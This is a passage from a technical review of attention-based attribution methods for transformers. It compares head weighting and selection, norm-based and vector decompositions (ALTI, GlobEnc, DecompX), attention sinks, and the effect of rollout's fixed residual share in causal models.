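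The coefficients come from ablation. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 more times. In each run they masked each source token with probability one half, so that no head in any layer could attend to it, and recorded the probability that the model would still produce its original text. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the unmasked tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that probability. The fitting took 1,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 examples, and the ablations took about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. This work is done once per model, after which scoring a new text requires only its attention weights and the stored coefficients.

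The researchers used two metrics. The top-5 drop is how far the log-probability of the generated text falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. For the linear datamodeling score, they removed sources at random many times and predicted each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remained. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities.

They ran two kinds of test, with 400 validation examples from each dataset and with both single tokens and sentences as sources:

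- For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, they traced answers back to the supplied context. The datasets were CNN DailyMail (news summaries), HotpotQA (questions that need two passages), Natural Questions and MS MARCO (both built from search queries).
- For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, they traced final answers back to that reasoning and to any supplied context. The datasets were DROP (reasoning about paragraphs) and Global Opinions QA (survey questions).

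AT2 consistently beat both the plain average and a gradient baseline that summed the absolute values of the derivatives for each source. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each example, a method that takes far more computation and was tested with 32 to 256 ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did very poorly. Coefficients trained on general collections (Dolly 15k for context, AGIEval for reasoning) worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences. On one A100 GPU, AT2 took less than half the time of a forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights.

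The gain also appeared in a practical task, answering HotpotQA questions from two relevant passages mixed with several distractors. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest, answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by a separate model fitted to 32 ablations.

These results are good evidence that attention weights hold usable information about influence when heads are weighted differently. They are weaker evidence about rollout, which the study did not test. Its baseline averages over layers as well as heads, whereas rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Some of the improvement may come from weighting layers rather than heads. In the paper's appendix, the largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini are mostly in the middle layers, while those for the other two models are spread more evenly across layers.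 Giving each layer a single coefficient might have recovered part of the gain for Phi-3.5-mini, the model on which the plain average failed most clearly.

The metrics also favored AT2 over the gradient baseline, because both measure the effect of ablation and AT2 was trained on ablations. AT2 also counts attention to a position as attention to the token there, at every depth. Its coefficients can give less weight to layers where mixing makes this misleading, but they can't undo the mixing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. Attention weights don't capture effects that depend on several tokens together. They also relate to the whole distribution of possible next words, so if a model gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities, its heads are likely to attend to evidence for both, whichever word it then produces.

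### A few heads against all of them

Keeping a few heads and ignoring the rest is simpler than weighting every head. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from research on retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage in a long input.

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored each head by the attention from a question's words to passages that annotators had marked as relevant. Seventy examples were enough to find useful heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the top 16 heads in models below 10 billion parameters and the top 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model, then ranked passages by the average attention from those heads. One of their baselines, In-Context Re-ranking, also ranks passages by attention but uses every head, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of selecting heads.

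The benefit of selecting heads varied widely. On LongMemEval, which asks questions about long chat histories, the share of relevant passages found in the top ten rose from 85.3% with all heads to 91.8% with the selected heads for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58.2% to 88.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, the average score rose only from 48.5 to 49.7 for the smaller model and from 47.1 to 50.1 for the larger one. For the smaller model, using all heads was slightly better on three of the eleven BEIR datasets that Zhang and colleagues report. Averaging across all heads can therefore lose very little retrieval accuracy or a lot, and the loss can't be determined from the average alone.

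Zhang and colleagues also checked that the heads mattered to the model's behaviour. When they masked the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed almost completely at finding a planted fact in a long text. Under an earlier definition, retrieval heads are those that copy words verbatim. Masking the top 32 heads by that definition did much less harm, and only 8 heads appeared in both lists. The set of heads considered important therefore depends heavily on the criterion, even when both criteria are meant to capture retrieval.

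More recent systems also use only selected heads. *DySCO* (2026), a method for long inputs, describes the usual practice as keeping the top 1–2% of heads, and *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) ranks passages by attention averaged over such heads only. Heads also differ in models that combine images and text. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), the heads classed as truthful attended to image regions relevant to the question, while those at the other end of the ranking mostly followed position, whatever the question was. Attention sinks, the tokens that get high weights regardless of the question, dominated the raw attention maps and made both patterns hard to see.

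In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) found that averaging attention over about ten selected heads gave a better measure of a language model's confidence in its answers than averaging over all heads or using only the best one. The usual measure adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an unusual phrasing can lower the confidence in a correct answer. They instead asked the model to judge its own answer, ignored the verdict, and weighted each token's log-probability by the attention it received during that step. They chose the heads using 1,000 validation questions.

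On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the score for telling right answers from wrong ones (the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) rose from 71.1 with equal token weights to 76.7 with the selected heads. When the weights came from the original generation instead of the judging prompt, the selected heads still helped, but the mean over all heads was significantly worse than equal token weights. Averaging over all heads can therefore be worse than ignoring attention, although this test measured confidence scoring rather than attribution and used old models.

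Selecting heads by how strongly they attend is also risky, because strong attention may not affect accuracy. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied heads that link an ambiguous word to the context that settles its meaning, such as a pronoun to its noun. They forced individual heads to put 99% of their attention on such a link and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy did not improve for many heads whose average attention to the link was already high. To test whether these heads were already doing their job as well as possible, they took two of them in EuroLLM 1.7B, a translation-capable language model, and varied the attention from 1% to 99%. Accuracy did not change significantly in either direction. They suspect that other heads supply the same information.

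These averages are taken over examples for one head at a time, not across heads, but the result still bears on which heads to merge. A head can attend to exactly the right word, and so look like the ideal head to keep, even when the prediction does not depend on it. It is also unsafe to conclude that a head is unimportant because changing it alone has little effect on the prediction. When several heads can substitute for one another, changing them one at a time understates their importance as a group.

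The choice of head seems to matter little in at least one setting. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) examined attention networks that operate on graphs rather than sequences. In a three-layer network with four heads per layer, using only one head from each layer for the attribution made little difference, whichever head it was. Yet faithfulness in the same study fell as the number of heads grew from one to eight. These networks are much smaller than language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads, so whether selecting heads helps in language models still needs to be tested.

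### Maximum, minimum and learned weights

Selection needs data, and some users of rollout prefer to replace the mean with another fixed rule. The two usual candidates take the largest or the smallest weight that any head gives to each pair of positions. Applied to the two-head example and rescaled to sum to 1, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | First token | Second token | What the rule assumes |
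|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | All heads write equally strongly and in the same direction |
| Maximum | 0.53 | 0.47 | Strong attention from any one head is enough |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 0.33 | A token matters only if every head attends to it |
| Coefficients 0.1 and 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | A head's strength is the same for all tokens and inputs |

The first three rules all rank the wrong token first because they use only the attention weights, which do not show that head 1 writes almost nothing.

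The difference between the fixed rules is clearer in a layer with more heads. Suppose one head out of sixteen puts 0.9 of its attention on a relevant word and 0.05 on an attention sink, while the other fifteen put 0.02 on the word and 0.9 on the sink. The mean gives the word 0.075 and the sink about 0.85. The minimum gives them 0.02 and 0.05, which discards the high weight that one head put on the word. The maximum gives both 0.9. It keeps the high weight on the word but can't separate the word from the sink, because it keeps the largest weight from any head regardless of why that head attends there.

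Taking the largest weight across heads gives rows that sum to at least 1, and taking the smallest gives rows that sum to at most 1, so total credit can grow or shrink from layer to layer unless the user rescales each row. The product of the layers' matrices is also no longer an average over sequences of heads.

There is little experimental evidence for using the minimum or maximum instead of the mean. Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, tested all three on a chest X-ray classifier, using 300 images. Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between the scores and the effect of removing parts of the image, was 0.11 for the mean, 0.11 for the minimum and 0.10 for the maximum. With standard deviations of 0.08 or 0.09, these are indistinguishable, and all three are low. The rules differed in how much of the image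 they highlighted. On a scale where lower values mean a simpler map, the mean scored 0.93, the minimum 0.63 and the maximum 0.16. Komorowski and colleagues chose the maximum for this reason. But they also discarded the lowest 99% of values, and did so only with the maximum, so the simpler map may be due more to the discarding than to the maximum.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) instead multiplies attention across layers separately for each head, drops values that do not stand out from that head's average, and only then combines the heads by mean or maximum. The paper argues that heads with flat attention dilute those with a clear pattern. The filter addresses flat heads but not heads that attend sharply and write little to the residual stream. Like the single-head flows of Metzger and colleagues, the method also links heads across layers by their numbers, which are arbitrary. It therefore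 misses every sequence that switches head numbers, which usually includes the one from a previous-token head to the induction head that depends on it.

Learned coefficients depend on a different assumption, that a head is about equally useful on every input. The evidence for this is fairly good. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients trained on general text carried over to specific tasks. When Lin and colleagues ranked Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads on two separate sets of questions from Natural Questions, the rank correlation was above 0.97. The assumption holds less well when the task changes. Lin and colleagues' score for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions was 76.7 with heads chosen on that dataset, but 72.7 with heads chosen on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text. The score with CoQA heads also varied much more from one random split to the next.

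Using such coefficients in rollout is not straightforward either. AT2 fits them to a sum over all layers, so they may not suit rollout, which multiplies across layers. They can also be negative, and the scores then can't be read as shares of credit. *GMAR* (2025) weights the heads within rollout but takes the weights from gradients, which makes it a hybrid of the two families.

### What speaks for the mean

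The mean's main advantage is that it needs no decisions, not even a choice of target. It also needs no training data, gives one graph for the whole network with rows that still add up to 1, and does not depend on how the heads are numbered. The alternatives that performed well all had to specify what the heads were for. Zhang and colleagues needed passages marked as relevant, Lin and colleagues needed answers marked as right or wrong, and AT2 needed tens of thousands of ablated runs. A map from selected heads shows only what those heads attend to, so someone who selects them for retrieval may miss whatever else the model is doing.

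Plain averages have also worked in some cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on tracing answers to their context, average attention was the best attention-based method and, for some but not all language models, performed nearly as well as a separate model fitted to ablations.

The strongest evidence for averaging comes from Maiorca and colleagues, who computed the average attention received by each token in 67 language models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. After they removed the general effect of position, each model's profile agreed with the consensus of the others at a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.02 for the consensus on a different document. They weighted each head by its output, but found similar agreement without the weighting. Individual heads have no counterparts in other models, so no single head can be stable across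 models in the way the average is.

Like AT2's baseline, this average runs over all layers at once and is not rollout. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the resulting profile is a property of the text rather than of the model. They found that it agreed about as well with the input sensitivities of Mamba and RWKV-4, two language models with no attention mechanism, as with those of a transformer. A profile shared by 67 models can indicate which words in a document tend to matter to language models, but it is poorly suited to explaining why one of them made a mistake that the others did not.

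## What do attention weights omit even within a single head?

Even in a well-chosen head, the weight $a^h_{ij}$ gives neither the length nor the direction of the vector $a^h_{ij} M^h x_j$ that arrives at position $i$. The layer then normalizes the result and passes it through the feed-forward block, and rollout omits both steps. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers added these parts back into the analysis one by one, mostly in BERT, so for models of that kind it is fairly clear how much each omission affects the attribution.

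### The length of what a head writes

The simplest repair replaces each weight with the length of the vector that the head writes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, call this norm-based analysis. The score is

$$\| a^h_{ij}\, M^h x_j \| = a^h_{ij}\, \| M^h x_j \| ,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. To score a whole layer, they add the heads' vectors first and then take the length, so heads that write opposite vectors from the same token cancel.

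Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on a separator token (which marks the end of a passage), 0.2 on "excellent" and 0.1 on "film". Suppose also that full attention to each token would make the head write vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1.5, respectively. Multiplying each length by its attention weight gives 0.07, 0.40 and 0.15. The separator gets 70% of the attention but accounts for only 11% of the sum of these weighted lengths, while "excellent" accounts for 65%.

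Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length $\|M^h x_j\|$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean. This variation was modest but not random; if it had been, weights would be a tolerable approximation. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so heads that attended to them more tended to write shorter vectors from them. The correlation was −0.34 for the CLS token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

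Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether lengths are also more useful than weights by training a German-to-English translation model and matching each English word with the German word that had the highest score. Measured against alignments made by people, the best layer had an error rate of 25.0% with lengths and 29.8% with weights, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established alignment program. The results for lengths and weights came from matching German words to the English word the decoder was reading. When the researchers used the word it was about to produce instead, the error rates rose to 41.4% with lengths and 47.7% with weights. The test measures agreement with human judgement, so it only indirectly supports using lengths to measure influence on the model.

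A more direct argument supports the norm-based score. With attention frozen, the derivative of the head's output with respect to $x_j$ is $a^h_{ij} M^h$, so the score is the length of that derivative applied to $x_j$. Maiorca and colleagues use this identity to explain why, in current language models, attention weighted by these lengths tracks the model's input sensitivities more closely than the attention weights alone.

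### Attention sinks

A head's weights at each position must add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. If no token in the context is relevant, the head can still write almost nothing by putting most of its weight on an attention sink, a token that $M^h$ maps close to zero. Earlier researchers had proposed that BERT's attention to the separator works this way, partly because changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support that explanation. Their translation model also gave heavy weights and short vectors to the token that ends a sentence. In a language model with a causal mask, the first token is a natural candidate for a sink because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

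Rollout treats a sink like any other token and credits it again at every layer. Suppose the first token is a sink in a causal model, and every later position gives it a mean weight $s$ in every layer. Let $q_l$ be the share of a later position's credit that lies on other tokens after layer $l$. Credit already on the sink stays there, because the first position attends only to itself. Of the rest, a fraction $r$ stays in place and a fraction $(1-r)(1-s)$ comes from other non-sink positions, which gives

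$$q_l = \big(r + (1-r)(1-s)\big)\, q_{l-1}, \qquad q_L = \big(1 - (1-r)s\big)^L .$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, only 1.4% of the credit remains on tokens other than the sink after 12 layers, and about 0.001% after 32. Even with $s = 0.2$, the sink has almost 97% of the credit after 32 layers. If $M^h$ maps the sink's vector to zero in every head, the correct credit for the sink's content is zero at any depth.

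Dropping the sink's score and rescaling the others does not correct the error. Suppose that in the first layer, position A attends only to the sink, which writes nothing, and position B attends only to itself. Each vector still contains only its own token, and normalization brings both to the same length before the next head reads them. If that head attends to both equally and copies what it reads, they contribute equally. But rollout has already assigned half of A's credit to the sink, so after rescaling, token A gets one third of the credit for what the head copied from the two positions and token B gets two thirds. The same error occurs in vision transformers if a user discards the credit assigned to register tokens, which are extra positions that represent no part of the image.

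A sink that writes nothing can still affect a head's output. If its attention weight is $s$, the output is $1-s$ times what the other tokens would write without it. Removing a sink with weight 0.7 would make the other tokens' contribution about 3.3 times as large. Norm-based scores don't capture this effect because they measure only what the sink itself writes. Engineers face the same issue when they shorten a language model's memory by discarding stored keys and values, and Maiorca and colleagues list keeping the sinks among the usual strategies.

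The length measurements come from a 2020 study of an old encoder and a small translation model, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in current systems. *The Truth Stays in the Family* shows that sinks also occur in newer image-and-text models.

### Contributions that oppose or cancel

Lengths share one limitation with weights: they are never negative. Suppose the vector at a position is the sum of contributions from three tokens,

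$$(3, 1) + (1, 2) + (-1, -1) = (3, 2) .$$

By length, the three tokens' contributions make up 46%, 33% and 21% of the total. But the third contribution pulls the result back toward zero. To show this, we can project each contribution onto the final vector, $(3, 2)$, by taking their dot product and dividing by 13, the final vector's squared length. The shares are then about 85%, 54% and −38%.

Cancellation can also happen between layers. A head in layer 3 may write a vector $v$ from some token, and a head in layer 8 may write $-v$ from the same token, so the two cancel. Rollout still counts both paths as positive credit, whether its matrices contain weights or lengths.

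For a classifier, the sign of a token's score is more useful when defined relative to a class, because a token can support one class and count against another. A single unsigned score cannot show both effects. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a pair in which one sentence followed from the other, earlier methods highlighted the words "or bolted", which mattered for the contradiction class but were not important for the class being explained.

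### The residual path and normalization

Layer normalization looks like an obstacle to dividing a vector among tokens, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. But for a single forward pass that number is known. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, a 2021 paper by the group behind norm-based analysis, uses this to split the result exactly. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalization, then

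$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g(y_j) = \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} .$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the complete vector $y$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The split works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every part is divided by the same $s(y)$.

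Applied to BERT's attention block, this gives each input position $j$ a vector

$$t_{ij} = g\Big( \sum_h a^h_{ij} M^h x_j + [i=j]\, x_i \Big) ,$$

where the bracket is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The residual path thus enters at its actual size and nobody has to choose $r$. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* then measures how much of the output comes from other positions. It adds up the vectors $t_{ij}$ for all $j \neq i$, takes the length of the sum, and divides this by itself plus the length of $t_{ii}$.

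The average share taken in from other positions was 18.8% for BERT-base and 16.2% for RoBERTa-base, a similar encoder with different training. Rollout, which gives attention and the residual path equal weight, implies 48.6% and 47.9%. Most of the difference comes from the residual path, which carries much longer vectors than attention writes. Even without normalization, the BERT-base figure was down to 22.3%. The share also varied widely, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, which a single constant cannot reproduce. Mask tokens, whose content the model has to infer from context, took in a relatively large share from other positions in the middle and later layers.

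The split is exact, but replacing vectors with their lengths discards direction. The method also excludes the feed-forward block and covers only one layer at a time. The paper measured mixing but did not test whether the scores predict what influences the model's output.

### New matrices in the old recursion

Two methods from 2022 use such measurements in rollout. Both multiply one matrix per layer, as Abnar and Zuidema did, but compute the matrices from the vectors instead of the attention weights. Comparing them with ordinary rollout therefore shows how much of ordinary rollout's inaccuracy comes from computing the matrices from attention weights.

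The first is ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, built on the vectors $t_{ij}$. They had two objections to Euclidean length. It ignores where a vector points, and because it squares each entry, the few dimensions in which transformers tend to have extremely large values dominate it. ALTI instead asks how close each contribution comes to the block's output $y_i$:

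$$d_{ij} = \| y_i - t_{ij} \|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})} .$$

The subscript 1 means that distance is the sum of absolute differences. In the three-token example, the output $(3, 2)$ has size 5 by this measure. The contributions lie at distances 1, 2 and 7, so their scores are 4, 3 and 0, which rescale to 57%, 43% and 0%. ALTI thus gives the third token no credit for building up the output, but the zero score does not show that the token opposes it.

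Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and recording the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives results for BERT on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full reviews), where higher values are better.

| Layer matrices, all multiplied as in rollout | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with a fixed residual share | 0.074 | 0.090 |
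| Euclidean length of $t_{ij}$ | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Euclidean distance from $t_{ij}$ to the output | 0.300 | 0.286 |
| Sum of absolute differences (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.308 |

Every row uses the same recursion, so the fourfold improvement on SST-2 comes entirely from the matrices. The largest gain comes from replacing length with distance, which suggests that direction matters more than length in these models. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method in the comparison, reached 0.223 and 0.214. ALTI also had the best results for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values, it picked out more similar sets of tokens than the gradient methods did. But it leaves out the classifier on top of the encoder, so it gives the same scores for every class.

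The second method, *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), extends the account to the end of the encoder layer by adding the second residual path and the second normalization. It uses Euclidean lengths. It leaves out the feed-forward block's output because the block's nonlinear function, unlike normalization, has no exact split. The block affects the result only indirectly, through the standard deviation in the second normalization.

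They compared the final scores with gradient × input, which multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the class score and takes the length of the result. The rank correlations below are for BERT on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Every row multiplies across layers in the same way.

| Layer matrices | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
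| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, fixed residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The fifth row shows that a more complete account is not always a better one, since adding only the first normalization wiped out all the gains. Modarressi and colleagues found that the learned scales $\gamma$ of the two normalizations tend to have extreme values in the same dimensions but in opposite directions, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel. For example, two contributions could be $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.5)$, so the first is longer. If the first normalization multiplies the second entry by 10, they become $(1, 1)$ and $(0.2, 5)$, and the second contribution is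 now far longer. If the next normalization multiplies the same entry by 0.1, the original order returns, so measuring lengths between the two steps gives the wrong order.

The problem seems to lie in Euclidean length as much as in the missing component. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference.

GlobEnc's high correlations with gradient × input are limited evidence of its accuracy, because gradient × input is itself an attribution method and can be wrong. In Ferrando and colleagues' deletion test, GlobEnc scored 0.174 on SST-2, well above rollout but below every gradient method they tried. Its advantage is speed. For 256 examples, computing all the variants in the GlobEnc study took 5 seconds in total, while computing gradients between every pair of vectors in adjacent layers took about 2 hours.

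### Vectors in place of scores

ALTI and GlobEnc reduce each contribution to one number before passing it to the next layer. DecompX, a later method by largely the same group as GlobEnc, keeps the vectors. It writes the vector at every position as a sum over the input tokens,

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k} ,$$

and sends each part through the layer separately. The attention step is

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, M^h x_{j \leftarrow k} .$$

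This is still a rollout-style recursion. Position $i$ receives the part of each position $j$'s vector that came from token $k$, weighted by attention. The residual path adds the old part to the new one, and normalization uses the split above. In the exact case described earlier, $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is $P_{ik}$ times the token's input vector. But because each part remains a vector, a later head can ignore, reverse or cancel it.

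The feed-forward block doesn't move information between positions, but it can change each token's share of a vector by amplifying some directions and suppressing others. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends norm-based analysis to these blocks and finds such effects in both encoders and causal language models. Dividing the block's output among tokens requires an approximation because the block contains a nonlinear function $f$. DecompX replaces $f$ with a straight line from the origin through the point that the forward pass reached. If a hidden unit receives a total input $u$, each token's part of that input is multiplied by the slope $f(u)/u$, so the parts still add up to the correct output.

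Other rules would also give scores that sum to the output, however. Let $f$ be the common function that returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If token A contributes 2 to a unit and token B contributes −3, the total is −1 and the output is 0. DecompX gives both tokens 0. A Shapley calculation, which averages each token's effect over the two possible orders of adding them, gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1. Under the Shapley scores, B suppressed the output that A would have produced alone, whereas under DecompX neither token had any effect. Both pairs of scores sum to 0, so the network's arithmetic doesn't settle which is right.

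Bias terms belong to no token, so a method must also decide how to attribute them. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the bias's dot product with each token's part. It then continues the decomposition through the classifier, which gives every token a signed score for every class. The token scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

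Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with mask tokens. Averaged over different proportions of masked tokens, the probability of the predicted class on SST-2 fell by 0.627 with DecompX, compared with 0.416 for ALTI, 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.307 for GlobEnc. DecompX also produced the largest drop on the other three datasets. When they kept only the 10% of tokens DecompX scored highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. It fell by 7.34 points with the next-best vector method and by 15.6 with the next-best gradient method.

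Part of this lead comes from DecompX's signed scores. The test measures how well a method finds tokens that support the predicted class, and the competing methods' unsigned scores also rank tokens highly when they count against it. Removing the classifier from DecompX hurt its results more than removing either the feed-forward block or the biases. Reducing vectors to single numbers at each layer, as GlobEnc does, also worsens results. With the classifier left out, DecompX differs from a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward block only in how it combines the layers, and it still did better. It beat the original GlobEnc even without biases or feed-forward blocks.

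These tests used two encoders and English classification tasks, and Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models. The closest current counterpart is the linear map in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. It has a matrix for each input token, which also gives that token's contribution to the output with its sign and direction intact.

Both approaches follow the vectors but treat attention weights as fixed, so, like rollout, they would give the first "Ada" no credit for making the induction head attend to "Byron".

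### Weights or recursion

In BERT, the matrices and the recursion both contribute to the problem, but changing the matrices produced most of the measured improvement. Multiplying across layers helps once the matrices are good. On SST-2, the product of GlobEnc's matrices for all twelve layers had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient × input, compared with 0.41 for the last layer's matrix alone.

In an independent comparison, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2 and measured how well several methods ranked the words that explain the label to a human reader. Rollout scored 27.9, ALTI 59.0 and DecompX 58.5, where 100 is perfect and random scores would get about 50. Rollout ranked the relevant words below the others more often than not, which would fit a map dominated by separators and punctuation,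 although the study did not check this. ALTI and DecompX scored about the same despite the large gap between them in the masking test, which illustrates that agreement with people is a different standard from faithfulness.

The second half of their study is more favorable to rollout. Ferreira and colleagues retrained the classifier so that its attributions had to match the human choices. When they applied this constraint to the last layer's attention, the attention map reached 87.6 but the DecompX scores stayed at 57.6, so the model had learned to put attention on the right words without relying on them more. When they applied it to rollout, rollout reached 89.1, ALTI 87.9 and DecompX 76.9, while the classifier's F1 on the test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. Apparently it was much harder to change the rollout map without changing what the model used. So rollout, despite its omissions, depends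 on a good deal of the computation.

The sources of attribution error found in BERT may not matter in the same proportions in current language models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a supplied text. They scored how well each method ranked the answer's tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random scores got 0.113 and rollout got 0.147. AttnLRP, which propagates relevance backward from the output using special rules for each component, got 0.565. Their own method, which uses only attention weights, got 0.601. For each input token, it takes the largest weight that any head in each layer gives that token from the position producing the next word, mixes in a constant so that one low value does not erase the score, and multiplies the results over all layers.

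That method doesn't use value vectors, signs, normalization or feed-forward blocks either, so omitting them can't explain why rollout did so badly on this task. The attention weights evidently contained the location of the answer, but rollout failed to extract it. The result is limited because Lan and colleagues counted only the best moment during the generation of each answer, and because attention is unusually well suited to finding an answer in a text. Their method also uses the strongest head instead of the mean and never passes credit through intermediate positions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences from rollout.

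## What does a fixed residual share do to the scores, especially in causal models?

Standard rollout gives every layer the same residual share, $r = 0.5$, without measuring it. In a deep causal model, this share largely determines whether rollout credits the beginning or the end of the text. Llama-3.1-8B, on which rollout did little better than chance, is such a model, with 32 layers and a causal mask.

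### One set of weights, three different winners

For two layers and any $r$, the rollout product expands to

$$P^{(2)} = r^2 I + r(1-r)\left(\bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)}\right) + (1-r)^2 \bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)} .$$

With the attention weights of the earlier three-token example, the last position's scores are:

| Residual share | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
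| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The first token scores highest when $r$ is below about 0.10, the second when it is between 0.10 and 0.42, and the third above that. Any of the three tokens can therefore rank first with the same attention weights, depending on $r$.

### How often a path goes through attention

In the random-walk reading of rollout, each layer brings an attention step with probability $1-r$, whatever the position and the earlier steps. The number of attention steps $S$ over $L$ layers therefore follows a binomial distribution:

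$$\Pr(S = k) = \binom{L}{k} (1-r)^k\, r^{L-k}, \qquad \text{with mean } L(1-r) .$$

(A step can end where it began, because positions also attend to themselves.)

With 32 layers and $r = 0.5$, the credit-weighted mean is 16 attention steps per path, and 95% of the credit lies on paths with 11 to 21 steps. The direct path up the residual stream, which has no attention steps, has weight $2^{-32}$, about one part in four billion. With $r = 0.9$, the mean is 3.2 steps and the direct path has weight $0.9^{32}$, about 0.034. Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore multiplies the direct path's weight by roughly 150 million.

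Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a more general version in which each layer has its own residual share. If every layer had the same attention matrix $A$, the rollout matrix would be an average of the powers $A^k$, each weighted by the probability of $k$ steps. When the matrices differ, the rollout matrix also depends on which layers the steps fall in.

A constant $r$ makes the average number of attention steps proportional to depth. At $r = 0.5$, credit takes an average of 6 attention steps in a 12-layer model and 40 in an 80-layer model. This is a strong claim about how information travels in large models, and its only basis is that a constant $r$ is convenient.

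### Drift toward the first token

Under a causal mask, an attention step can only leave credit where it is or move it to an earlier position, so credit that reaches the first position stays there.

To see the effect of the mask alone, suppose that every position attends equally to everything it can see. For three tokens,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

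With two layers and no residual share, the last position's row is

$$\tfrac13 (1, 0, 0) + \tfrac13 \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right) + \tfrac13 \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) \approx (0.61,\ 0.28,\ 0.11) .$$

The first token gets 61% of the credit even though each position attends equally to every token the mask allows. Without the mask, uniform attention would give each token a third of the credit at any depth. The next table shows the last position's scores, in percent, for more layers and other values of $r$.

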